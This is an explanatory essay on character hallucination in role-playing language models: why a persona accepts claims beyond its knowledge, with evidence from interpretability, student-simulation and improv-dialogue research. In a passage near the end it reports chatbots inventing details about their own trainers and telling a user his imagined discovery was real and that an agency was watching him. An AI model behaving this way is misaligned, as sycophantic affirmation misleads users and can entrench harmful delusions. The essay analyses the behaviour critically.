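# Why language models playing a character accept claims the character could not know

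## What it means for a persona to accept what it cannot know

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text one piece at a time. One use of these chatbots is role-play, in which a user or software developer describes a character and the model writes that character's side of the conversation. The character, or persona, may come from history or fiction, or the user may have invented it. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) lists games, tutoring and companionship among the uses of role-play, and cites a May 2025 industry report that put the number of monthly users of one service, Character.AI, at more than 25 million.

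Language models playing a character often accept claims the character could not know. A user mentions a later century, another fictional world, or an evening the two supposedly spent together, and the model answers as though the character were familiar with it. How often this happens varies widely between models. Researchers classify it as a form of character hallucination, which covers any reply that does not fit the character's identity or knowledge. The term goes back to Character-LLM, a 2023 role-play model.

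### How a persona is set up

A chat model's input begins with a system prompt, which the developer of the app or game writes and the user usually never sees. The conversation follows, alternating between the user's turns and the model's. The persona's description, called its profile, is normally in the system prompt, but someone role-playing in an ordinary chat window may type it as their first message.

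Profiles vary widely in length. According to *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, even one sentence makes a difference. The fuller template in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) covers name, age, occupation, temperament, skills, manner of speaking, historical period, personal history and relationships. In *Deep Persona* (2026), an expert is first interviewed in a structured format about each simulated person's motives and emotional patterns, instead of supplying a label such as "a depressed patient". Many profiles also contain rules for playing the part. The prompt in *PersonaCUABench* (2026) includes the instruction "Stay fully in character" and a rule against announcing that the model is role-playing.

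No profile lists everything its persona doesn't know. Most of the knowledge boundary, the line between what the persona could and could not know, follows from the rest of the profile. For example, a persona living in an English village in 1125 could not know about potatoes, Shakespeare or the telephone. In *CHARM*, a test built on 40 real and fictional characters, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish between temporal boundaries, which keep modern concepts from historical characters, and cross-universe boundaries, which exclude people and things from outside the character's own story or history. Some developers try to build the boundary into the profile. For *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025), annotators rewrote the source material on 15 fictional characters from each character's point of view, leaving out editors'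 speculation and popularity polls.

The model that receives the profile has already gone through several rounds of training, and the rival explanations below mostly attribute the smith's behaviour to different rounds. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. It learns both facts and characters from this text. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* describes this stage as learning to simulate heroes, villains and philosophers, and says later training selects one character, the helpful Assistant. In instruction tuning, developers then show the model example conversations in which a request gets a useful reply, and some add role-play dialogues, as Chen, Wang and colleagues note in *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of the field. Next, in preference training, people or another model judge the replies, and reinforcement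 learning makes the better-rated kind more likely. Safety training uses similar methods to teach the model to decline harmful or forbidden requests, and these learned replies are called safety refusals. Alignment training is the general name for the work after pre-training that aims at a helpful, honest and harmless model. Anthropic's training materials have included transcripts in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma, and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably.

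### One question, five replies

In an invented example, a model's profile describes a village smith in England in 1125 and includes an instruction to stay in character. A user asks, "Remember the steam engine you mended for my uncle last spring?"

The question is only about the smith's memory, but it presupposes, or takes for granted without asserting, that there was a steam engine, that the smith mended it, and that the user has an uncle. The user could have an uncle, but Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, almost six centuries after the smith's time.

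"Aye, and a stubborn brute it was. Does it still run?" This reply is an example of acceptance, in which the persona treats as true a claim that the user supplied and that lies beyond its knowledge boundary. No smith of 1125 could have given it, and the date in the profile had no effect. The fault is easy to miss because the reply is fairly good conversation, friendly and in a smith's voice.

Suppose instead the smith answers, "You're mistaken, friend. Newcomen won't build his engine for another six hundred years." The false claim has now met resistance, and the history is right. The trouble is who is speaking. In a leak, the persona states or uses something that the model knows, or has been shown, but that the persona could not know. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* has a specimen from a game set in medieval China. A player asked a character what to cook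 with ketchup and potatoes. The character suggested deep-frying the potatoes, but pointed out that ketchup "wasn't available during the Song dynasty", since China did not yet know tomatoes. (It did not know potatoes either, so the reply leaks on one ingredient and accepts the other.)

Knowledge the character shouldn't have can come from the model's prompt as well as its training. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes a game character who speaks no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say, in Spanish, that they have hidden a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character mentions a mirror in the warehouse. The game had given the model the whole scene, including the Spanish dialogue, which the model understands. Stealth and deduction games stop working if characters reveal information they couldn't have understood.

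A third smith says, "I know nothing of that, but I was laid up with a burnt hand last spring, and my brother Wat kept the forge." The burn and the brother are invented, since neither the profile nor the user mentioned them, but they contradict nothing. Any persona that talks for more than a minute has to invent details, because no profile covers last night's supper or the price of iron. Invention is a problem when it contradicts the profile or something the persona said earlier.

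For this profile, the best reply is probably something like "A what? I've steam enough off the quenching trough, but I never heard of an engine made of it. What did your uncle bring me?" This is an in-character denial, a reply that shows ignorance, puzzlement or disagreement while staying in the role. The smith doesn't know that the claim is an anachronism, and he only has to find the words strange to reply this way.

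Or the model may drop the smith and write that it is an AI and that nobody had steam engines in 1125. The user then gets accurate information but loses the character, which goes against the instruction in the profile. Breaking character is sometimes right. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, holds that by default a persona should never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. But a user who asks the smith about an uncle's engine is hardly asking whether the smith is an AI.

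Real replies mix these behaviors. "The boiler had split, so I riveted a plate over it" accepts the repair, invents the fault and leaks the fact that it was a boiler, which the user never mentioned. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model playing Marilyn Monroe that was asked who the 41st president of the United States was. The persona says she doesn't know because she died in 1962, then names George H. W. Bush anyway. Even knowing the year of her own death is arguably a leak. The reply would pass a check for denials but fail a check for leaks.

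### When going along is a mistake

The steam engine is an easy case because the profile gives the year as 1125, so a smith who remembers the engine contradicts an instruction the model was given. This is clear without guessing what the user wanted. The developer's text also normally outranks the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority, with the higher prevailing in a conflict, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to lean towards the operator, the business that deployed the model, in most genuine conflicts with a user.

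When a prompt only implies the limits of a persona's knowledge, what the persona should know is still somewhat debatable. "You are Marilyn Monroe", with no further detail, might mean the woman as she was in 1962, or it might mean her voice and manner applied to this week's news. Bai and colleagues take the first reading as their default but explicitly leave open which behaviour is desirable. Adding a year to the profile, or a rule that the persona knows nothing of later times, removes most of the ambiguity.

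A user might instead ask, "Remember the ploughshare you mended for my uncle last spring?" This is plausible, since smiths mended ploughshares. The profile doesn't list the smith's customers, so it neither confirms the repair nor rules it out, and he can say yes without contradicting anything. Whether he should depends on what the character is being used for.

In a game, a player who talks a character into a shared past may be having fun or cheating. PC Gamer quotes one who convinced a character that he had got her pregnant and then demanded child support. Other players joined in with suggestions, while the magazine saw people making a mockery of the game's canon. If a smith who sells swords accepts a false memory of a promised discount, the designers will certainly care. In a museum, a visitor may go home believing whatever the smith confirmed, so it is safer for him to be puzzled than to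 agree. In a training simulation, it often matters that every trainee meets the same person. The platform behind *Deep Persona* is used to train and assess soft skills. If a simulated patient agrees that she promised last week to stop drinking, that trainee is now dealing with a different, perhaps easier, patient than the other trainees.

Researchers also differ on whether a model should invent details about its character. In one procedure from *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), the model receives a sex, age, education level and income and must invent a believable person, described in 120 to 150 words, with hobbies and a most memorable experience. Under the scoring rubric in *MOA* (2025), a reply scores poorly if it adds several attributes missing from the persona description, and the model should generally refuse questions that go beyond the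 character's knowledge.

Sometimes the user is adding to the story rather than testing the smith or misremembering. "I'm your new apprentice, and I've let the fire go out" invites the smith to play along, and insisting that he has no apprentice would make the story dull. The profile doesn't mention apprentices, so the model must guess from a line or two of text whether the user wants to add one. The user may even want the smith to accept something he could not know. Someone who wrote the profile for an evening's entertainment may bring in the steam engine to watch a medieval craftsman take one apart. Askell and colleagues observe that later instructions generally take precedence over earlier ones, except that a user may set up a game at the start whose rules govern later messages. A message that changes those rules can look identical to one that follows them. An experiment on acceptance therefore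 needs claims that the profile plainly excludes, since a persona's acceptance of a plausible claim, such as one about a ploughshare, proves very little.

### What the model knows and what the smith knows

This depends on a distinction between the model's knowledge and the persona's. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the account that many later writers start from. A language model, given some text, assigns probabilities to what comes next. If the text contains a description of a character followed by the user's words, a likely continuation is the kind of reply that someone fitting the description would give. The paper calls the machinery the simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. In the smith's case, the simulator has learned about Newcomen, boilers and many fictional smiths. The smith exists only in the text the simulator writes,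 so it has to write his ignorance just as it writes his accent.

In one of their examples, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may name France as the current champions. It cannot reveal the newer result because it never learned it. The model playing the smith, however, has learned about steam engines and must keep that knowledge out of its answers.

Shanahan and colleagues also compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, rather than an actor who has studied the part in advance. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one; it gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then has it generate that reply again, a different object may appear. Similarly, the model playing the smith has no record of last spring's customers to consult,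 only the profile, the conversation so far and whatever is usual for smiths. The user writes half of that conversation. As it goes on, it can extend or overwrite the brief description at the start, so a user can, "deliberately or unwittingly", coax the agent into quite another part. On this view, the remark about the uncle's engine is both a question to the smith and part of the text that determines who the smith is.

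That account covered models straight out of pre-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend it to assistants that have also had later training, though they say they are unsure how complete a description it is. They also give a reason to doubt that acceptance is inevitable. In a passage that a pre-trained model completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to represent both what Linda believes and what David intends. A model that can keep track of Linda's beliefs should presumably be able to keep track of a smith's.

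There are four possible explanations for why the smith remembers the engine anyway. The model's general knowledge may get into the answer, because its training data included a lot about steam engines and the question leads it to present that knowledge as the smith's own. Skill at storytelling may lead the model to treat the user's claim as part of the plot and write what would plausibly come next. Preference training may have produced sycophancy, a habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, which persists when the model plays a character. Refusal training may not apply, because it taught the model to turn down harmful requests and a question about a steam engine is harmless.

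## How the model's general knowledge enters the persona's answers

The simplest explanation of the smith's reply is that the model recognises "steam engine", retrieves related facts, and uses them in its answer unless something suppresses them. The smith mentions a boiler because the model associates steam engines with boilers.

### From a familiar name to a recalled fact

Researchers have traced these steps in fairly small models, using factual questions. A model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. Parts of the layers called attention heads copy information between word positions. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) followed sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" through Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Early attention heads gathered the film's name at its last word.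 Later heads extracted the relevant fact and moved it to the end of the sentence, where the model would produce the next word.

Gemma 2 answered questions about a thing more accurately when they used its common name instead of a rare alias. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested 500 pairs of names, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F, and found that the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. When they copied the model's whole internal state at the name from the common-name question into the alias question, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. Nearly all the benefit of the common name was therefore already present in the model's internal state at the name.

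When the user asks about last spring's repair, a smith who answers has to say something about the job, and the obvious answer is a cracked boiler or a stuck piston. The model therefore draws on what it knows about steam engines, even though the user didn't ask for a fact about them. It uses its knowledge more directly when the user does ask for a fact, as when a monk in RPEval, a role-play test, names the director of *Inception*.

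### Why a prompt can't make the model forget

A model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. A character profile doesn't change the weights, so the model processes "you are a smith in 1125" with the same weights that hold what it learned about Newcomen's steam engine. An instruction to know nothing of later times can make an ignorant reply more likely, but it doesn't remove the facts about steam engines. The model even needs some of these facts, since it uses the rough date of the steam engine's invention to work out that the smith has never heard of one.

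An actor playing the smith also knows about steam engines, but can still act confused when someone mentions one. So the model's knowledge can't be the whole explanation, and the model must also be failing to keep that knowledge out of its reply.

People who build simulated students have run into the same problem. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls it the competence paradox. Developers train a model to be broadly capable, then ask it to behave like someone who has learned only part of a subject. A real pupil who has never understood borrowing in subtraction makes the mistakes that follow from that gap, and repeats them on similar sums. The model does understand borrowing, and Yuan and colleagues argue that it can't "unknow" it. Its mistakes can then look like an expert's reasoning with an error added.

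Yuan and colleagues propose specifying the student's state of knowledge. Developers would write down which concepts, strategies and resources the student can use at a given moment, which misconceptions cause the errors, and whether teaching changes any of this. A scale from E0 to E4 measures how fully they have done so. At E0 nobody has defined what the student knows, at E3 an explicit set of misconceptions determines the errors, and at E4 the developers have fitted the student's state to data from real learners. A profile that gives the smith a trade, a village and a date is close to E0, because the model has to infer almost everything about what he doesn't know. Yuan and colleagues base their claim that models can't unknow things on how models work, and they don't test it.

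### When an assistant doesn't know

Chat models sometimes decline to answer, most clearly when a user asks about someone unfamiliar to the model. To study what happens inside the model in these cases, Ferrando and colleagues sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into two groups. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they compared the share of known names that activated it with the share of unknown names. Some features responded almost exclusively to one group. One was active for LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another for a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and a made-up song, "Turquoise Submarine".

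To see whether these features affected the answers, the researchers used a technique called steering: as the model processed a question, they added a feature's direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to its internal state. With the unknown-entity feature turned up, the smaller Gemma 2 model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also declined to say where LeBron James was born. Turning up the known-entity feature made refusals slightly rarer. For example, the model gave a date of birth for Wilson Brown, whom it would normally have declined to discuss.

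Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports something similar in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer, because a circuit that is normally on makes it say that it has too little information. A well-known name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a "known entities" feature that suppresses this circuit, and the model answers. The circuit stays on for the unknown name Michael Batkin, but when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude said that Batkin plays chess. Claude can also make this kind of error without intervention. If it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the recognition may still suppress the circuit, and Claude then makes up a plausible answer.

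The same mechanism may explain the smith's answers. The model recognises "steam engine", which suppresses its tendency to decline, so the smith answers. Whether a term is familiar depends on the model's training, not on what was known in 1125. If this is right, the smith should be better at denying knowledge of a machine the user has just invented than of a steam engine, although both are equally strange to him.

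That is an inference, because these experiments tested an assistant answering factual questions, with no character to play. The reluctance may be specific to the assistant. Outside the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A persona might lack the reluctance from the start, in which case recognition would have nothing to suppress.

Later work also found that a model can detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer the question. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the smaller Gemma 2 model about real and invented places, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From the fifth of its 26 layers onward, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state separated the invented names from the real ones perfectly. The model still made up answers to about 70% of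 the questions about invented things. The direction in its internal state that distinguished real from invented names was almost at right angles to the one that produced a refusal, and the angle was nearly the same before and after instruction tuning.

Models also differ in how they use the familiarity signal. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models with questions about 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 fabricated ones. All four model families represented the difference between the real and fabricated ones internally, but only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. Qwen3-14B answered anyway, mostly wrongly. In Gemma-4-12B, steering along the familiarity direction could raise refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, or lower refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity is separate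 from the policy that turns it into a refusal.

The most serious doubt concerns steering itself. Che and Li repeated the published experiment with the unknown-entity feature and got a large effect, with refusals on unknown names rising from 33% to 79%. But steering that strong pushes the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When they set it to a high but natural value, refusals rose by only 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. They also copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known one. This produced about an eighth of the normal difference in refusals, again too little to distinguish from chance. These single features may therefore play only a small part in whether the model answers. The broader finding, that models represent whether a name is familiar and that something else helps determine whether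 they answer, is better supported.

### Pupils who read too well

Evidence from simulated schoolchildren is much closer to role-play. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. The pupils had given more than 71,000 answers to 750 reading-comprehension questions about 156 short texts. The researchers prompted the model to simulate a Norwegian fifth-grader taking a reading test and to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would. The prompt included the sentence "The student may not always answer correctly."

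The simulated students nearly always answered correctly. Real pupils got 68.7% of the questions right in the benchmark half of the data, while six models playing pupils scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing scored only 37.8%, but the spread of its scores across simulated pupils was closer to the real spread than any model's. Giving the instructions in Norwegian didn't solve the problem. The newer and more capable models were slightly worse simulators, with GPT-5.4 scoring 97.4% against 95.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences.

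A reading test is an unusual kind of knowledge boundary because the pupil is allowed to read the text that contains the answers. The model's correct answers therefore show a skill the child lacks more than a fact the child hasn't learned. The prompt is also vague about what a typical fifth-grader gets wrong. More explicit prompts helped only sometimes. When Balog and Bakken told two models to act as below-average students, one still got nearly everything right.

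Their own method takes information away from the model instead. In the first stage, the model reads the text and writes down at most four facts from it, roughly the number of items an adult can hold in working memory. The program then deletes the text, and in the second stage the model answers from those facts alone. This reduced the gap between the simulated and real averages from between 27 and 30 percentage points to between 3 and 13, with the smallest gap for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model. Keeping randomly chosen facts worked about as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from the limit itself. A variant that let the model see each question before it picked two facts left a gap of 23 to 28 points, presumably because a capable model picks the two facts that matter.

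This supports the general-knowledge explanation up to a point, because the model stopped using the information once it could no longer access it. But the method works only because the information was in the prompt. A developer can delete a reading passage, but knowledge of the steam engine is in the model's weights. Balog and Bakken note that even without the passage, the model answers with its full command of language and can still rule out unlikely options. The simulated pupils also struggled with different questions than the real pupils did. The difficulty of individual questions correlated at 0.895 between the two halves of the real pupils, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but at only 0.22 to 0.38 between the memory-limited models and the real pupils.

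### Knowledge that slips out in conversation

The simulated pupils in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) had much more specific profiles. They were part of a system for teachers to practise on, and each profile described what the child had mastered, the child's misconceptions and how the child reasoned. The three scenarios covered first-grade addition, third-grade subtraction with regrouping (borrowing from the next column) and a fifth-grade science lesson about a mystery substance. Xu and colleagues use the term competence leakage for replies that show more knowledge or skill than the profile allows.

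The study covered 3,339 utterances from 130 conversations. The conversations were chosen because human annotators had found at least one violation of the pupil's profile in each, so the figures show which kinds of mistakes occurred, but not how often simulated pupils make mistakes in general. The most common kind was leaked knowledge, such as a correct method the child hadn't learned. It accounted for 36.5% of the violations in addition, 66.9% in subtraction and 55.4% in science. A further 8% to 12% were leaks of self-awareness, in which a pupil noticed her own misconception, or learned from the lesson when the profile required her to stay confused. In the addition scenario, the two kinds of leak together made up less than half of the violations. The rest included failures to show abilities that the profile gave the pupil, which too much knowledge can't explain.

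Xu and colleagues then retested some of the leaks by giving several models the teacher's remark that had come just before each one, in four different ways. The table shows the share of replies in which GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original leaks, broke the profile again.

| How the model received the teacher's remark | Subtraction | Mystery substance |
|---|---|---|
| On its own, as a single question | 61.7% | 21.6% |
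| With the earlier conversation in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| After a replay of the earlier conversation | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| After a new version of the conversation, with the model's own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

GPT-5.3-chat had the same knowledge of subtraction in both rows, but leaks became considerably more frequent when the conversation changed. General knowledge makes a leak possible, but other factors determine whether it happens. Xu and colleagues suggest that in a longer exchange the model has to balance keeping the misconception against responding to the teacher, who is trying to lead the child to the right answer.

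The same replay compared five model configurations, all from OpenAI. More capable models generally leaked less often, but the comparison is biased against GPT-5.3-chat because the test used remarks that had already caused it to leak. More reasoning before the reply didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on single questions but more in conversations.

### Before and after instruction tuning

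If pre-training supplies the knowledge, a model with no other training should also give characters knowledge they could not have. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared how well seven pre-trained models and further-trained versions of them wrote the human side of conversations. The pre-trained models were generally much better. On three collections of online text, their output scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means statistically indistinguishable from human writing, while the instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower.

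However, Kang and colleagues write that both kinds of model struggle to "unknow" what a person of a given age or education wouldn't know. Pre-trained models do reproduce many typical human errors and wrong methods, though usually less often than people do. The difficulty both kinds share fits the idea that the problem starts in pre-training, but Kang and colleagues mention it only in their discussion of open problems and give no measurements for it.

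They did measure a related habit. In a travel-planning task, the simulated user had a private list of preferences, and the assistant opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The human in the original conversation said he was fine, and so did the pre-trained model. The instruction-tuned model said it was good and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Overall, instruction-tuned models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, against about 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for pre-trained models. This isn't a leak, because the user was entitled to know his own preferences. But a model that puts whatever it has been given into its first reply seems likely to do the same with things the character shouldn't know, like the overheard Spanish in Zhang's game.

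### Famous characters and invented ones

A famous persona's name can also bring general knowledge into the answers. The smith's profile contains no name that the model would recognise, so the steam engine comes up only because the user mentions it. With Marilyn Monroe, the name in the profile is enough to bring up facts about her, including what happened after her death. Models might therefore play famous characters worse, or perhaps better, since they know so much more about them.

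Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, found almost no difference between how well models played known characters and invented ones. They wrote profiles in the same format for 109 characters from well-known films, dramas and animations and for 102 newly invented ones, and had five open models play them. In single-question interviews, where scores averaged around 4.5, known characters scored slightly higher with some models, but never by more than 0.07. In longer scenes with several characters, the invented ones scored higher with all five models, by 1.7 to 4.5 points on averages of roughly 20 to 43. Only one of these differences was statistically significant. Swapping names and personal details between known and invented characters also made little difference.

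This is only weak evidence against the general-knowledge explanation. The scores measure the overall quality of the role-play, including consistency, manner of speech and storyline, so a character could occasionally show knowledge it shouldn't have and still score well. The profiles also averaged 550 to 620 words, so a model had less need to rely on its general knowledge. Jun and colleagues warn that familiarity may matter when profiles are less detailed, and many users write little more than "You are Marilyn Monroe."

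### Whose beliefs does the model act on?

A persona may also hold a belief that contradicts the model's general knowledge. Researchers tested this with Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using "Qwen3" itself as the persona. They wrote about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 holds a false belief, for instance that the enzyme carbonic anhydrase uses magnesium, when it uses zinc. After training the model on these documents, they asked it 16 questions, half about what Qwen3 believes and half about the enzyme. They repeated this with other beliefs and with five system prompts, including one that called the model Qwen, one that called it Claude and one that asked it to role-play as Qwen.

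Under every prompt, the trained model said that Qwen3 held the false belief. It was more likely to state the falsehood as fact when the prompt called it Qwen, and most likely when the prompt asked it to role-play as Qwen. The effect was moderate and varied from one belief to another. The model hardly adopted a false belief about haemoglobin, or beliefs that could hurt someone, such as one about when a toxic nickel compound can form. The researchers considered this a largely negative result because they had thought a much stronger effect was plausible.

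The documents had even less effect when the researchers put up to 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) of them into the conversation instead of training the model on them. The model accepted that Qwen3 held the false belief, then gave the correct answer about the enzyme. Changing the system prompt made no difference. The fear for the smith is roughly the same, that a model could understand what the character believes and still answer from its own knowledge. However, the set-up was only loosely like role-play, because the documents arrived in a user's message, followed by an unrelated question, and nothing presented them as a profile to follow. The researchers themselves considered this part of the experiment rough.

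Another of their tests comes closer to a knowledge boundary. They asked Qwen3-32B about events that took place after its original training data ended, and it declined to answer 36% to 56% of the time, depending on the prompt. After they trained it on the facts, it always answered when there was no system prompt. It declined about 5% of the time with a prompt that called it Qwen, and 17% of the time with a prompt to role-play as Qwen, a model that should have had no information about these events. The role made some difference, but the trained model still usually stated the facts. However, Qwen3's training cutoff is a much less obvious boundary than the year 1125.

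### A memory with nothing behind it

All of this evidence concerns information the model has from training or from a text in its context, and the general-knowledge explanation is strongest there. It explains well why the smith mentions a boiler, but it is less useful for explaining why he remembers mending a steam engine for the user's uncle last spring. That repair never happened, so no training document describes it.

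Anthropic's misfiring circuit might account for part of it. If "steam engine" is familiar enough to suppress the "don't know", the model could go on to make up the rest of the story, much as Claude does when it recognises only a person's name. This explanation applies only when the question contains something famous. A user might instead say, "Remember the supper we had at my cousin Aldith's, the night her barn roof fell in?" General knowledge of suppers and barns helps the model supply a plausible stew, but it has no information about this cousin or this night. If recognition decided the answer, the unfamiliar name and event ought to make the smith more likely to say that he doesn't remember. When he says it was a fine supper until the roof came down, he is relying on the user's question, which is the only account of that evening.

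## How skill at storytelling leads a model to build on the user's claim

A novelist could easily continue the line about supper at cousin Aldith's. The line already contains a supper, a cousin and a barn, and the next speaker might add who was sitting under the roof when it fell. According to the storytelling explanation, a model playing the smith builds on the user's claim in much the same way.

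The habit could come from the fiction in the model's pre-training data. When a character mentions an evening that two people shared, the author is usually telling the audience that it happened, and the other character remembers it. A model that has learned to predict this kind of dialogue would therefore be likely to write a smith who remembers the supper. A flat denial would also leave the user with little to talk about except whether the supper took place.

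Skill at storytelling accounts for the false memories that general knowledge couldn't explain. It also explains the steam engine example if the model takes the user's question as a sign that, in this story, a smith in 1125 repairs steam engines.

But good fiction also depends on what characters don't know. A detective story doesn't work if every suspect knows what the detective has found out, and a novelist writing about a medieval smith would probably make him baffled by a steam engine. Better storytelling might therefore mean more in-character denials. Asking a model to write as the scene's author doesn't achieve this, though, since Zhang found that it leaks nearly as much as role-play. To accept the user's claim, a model needs the habit of treating whatever the other speaker says as true, which is narrower than storytelling skill and which improvising actors learn deliberately.

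### The "yes, and" rule

Improvising actors have no script and usually little or no scenery, so they learn where and who they are from each other's lines. *Grounding Conversations with Improvised Dialogues* (Cho and May, 2020) describes the rule of thumb that helps them do this. An actor accepts the reality of what the other has said (the "yes") and then adds something to it (the "and"). If one actor says that the boat is sinking and the other says that there isn't a boat, the scene stalls. The smith who answers "Aye, and a stubborn brute it was. Does it still run?" is following both parts of the rule.

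Cho and May thought that chatbots should follow the "yes, and" rule more often. Chatbots at the time tended to repeat themselves or give replies like "I don't know", which made sense but ended the conversation. So the researchers built SPOLIN, a collection of exchanges that follow the rule, named after Viola Spolin, who devised the acting exercises known as theatre games. Paid workers listened to the improvised scenes in a podcast, *Spontaneanation*, and transcribed every "yes, and" they heard. They found 10,959, about a quarter of all the turns. To collect more, the researchers trained a classifier on these examples and used it to search a large set of film dialogue. The workers checked its suggestions, the researchers retrained it on the results, and after four rounds they had 26,435 exchanges.

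Cho and May then sorted 200 of these by type. Only 15% contained an explicit agreement such as "Yeah" or "Sure". In 78% the speaker implied agreement, as when one person asks another to pull up a plate for a photograph and the other apologises for the glare off the coleslaw. The smith can likewise accept the steam engine by grumbling about its weight, which a check for words of agreement would miss. The other 7% were "yes, buts", in which the speaker accepts the reality but turns down a suggestion. In one, a speaker announces that everyone must say the chant for the king, and the other objects that it is too erotic but doesn't question that the king or the chant exists. A smith who swears never to touch another steam engine has also fully accepted the claim, though he sounds uncooperative.

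The labels also weaken the idea that a character must accept a claim to keep a scene going. Cho and May counted some replies as "yes, and" even though the speaker noticed a possible inconsistency and asked for clarification, because the question still moved the conversation on. The smith's best reply, "A what?" followed by a question about what the uncle brought him, looks like one of these. Cho and May did not count outright contradictions, which made up only 5% of a sample of 200 exchanges that broke the "yes, and" rule. That isn't their rate in fiction generally, because the classifier had picked the film exchanges as likely to follow the rule.

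Training on the SPOLIN collection changed how models replied. Cho and May fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, on different sets of dialogue and asked people to rank the replies by how well they followed the rule. One prompt ended "I'm sure she remembers me." A model trained on casual conversations answered that it didn't know her, while a model trained on SPOLIN answered, "Yeah, she's a bit of a mystery." The second model claimed to know a woman who existed only in the other speaker's line. The average improvement was modest. On a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), the average rank was 3.67 for the model trained on casual conversations, 3.41 for the one trained on SPOLIN, and 1.92 for the improvisers' own replies. Examples of this kind of dialogue can evidently teach a model to accept claims. It is unclear how much current chatbots learned to do so from the fiction in their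 training data, since they have had a great deal of other training as well.

### "Yes, and yes"

Current chatbots may follow improvisers' "yes, and" rule too well. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, analyse transcripts of long conversations as a literary critic would and find a pattern they call affirmative narration, in which the chatbot accepts what the user offers and builds on it. Improvisers do this too, but they also develop a scene through resistance and tension. Chatbots, in this account, validate the user at every stage, which Roine and colleagues call "yes, and yes". They attribute the acceptance partly to sycophancy, and the way chatbots build on it to next-word prediction, which draws on story templates that recur throughout a culture, such as the lone inventor or the machine that falls in love.

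One example is a two-hour conversation in 2023 between the journalist Kevin Roose and the chatbot of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Roose asked who had trained it, and it named Alice, Bob and Carol, stock names from textbook examples. He asked for their surnames, which presupposed that they were real people. The chatbot supplied Smith, Jones and Lee, with a little story about each. Then he asked whether those were their real names. It said that they weren't, and that its trainers were hiding their identities from it. The chatbot made the premise of each question part of its story.

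In the second case, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, came to believe over three weeks in 2025 that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Whenever he wanted a reality check, the chatbot added a new development to the story. When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it brought up Michael Faraday and Leonardo da Vinci. When government agencies ignored his warnings about the discovery, it told him that a security agency was probably watching him.

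These transcripts came from journalists and from lawsuits, including several over users' suicides, so they over-represent conversations that went badly. They don't show how often chatbots behave this way, or separate skill at storytelling from a tendency to please the user. The Bing conversation is slight evidence that the two can differ. After the chatbot declared its love for Roose, he tried to change the subject, but it kept returning to the love story. A chatbot that merely agreed with its user would have dropped it.

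### RoleBreak and Narrator Mode

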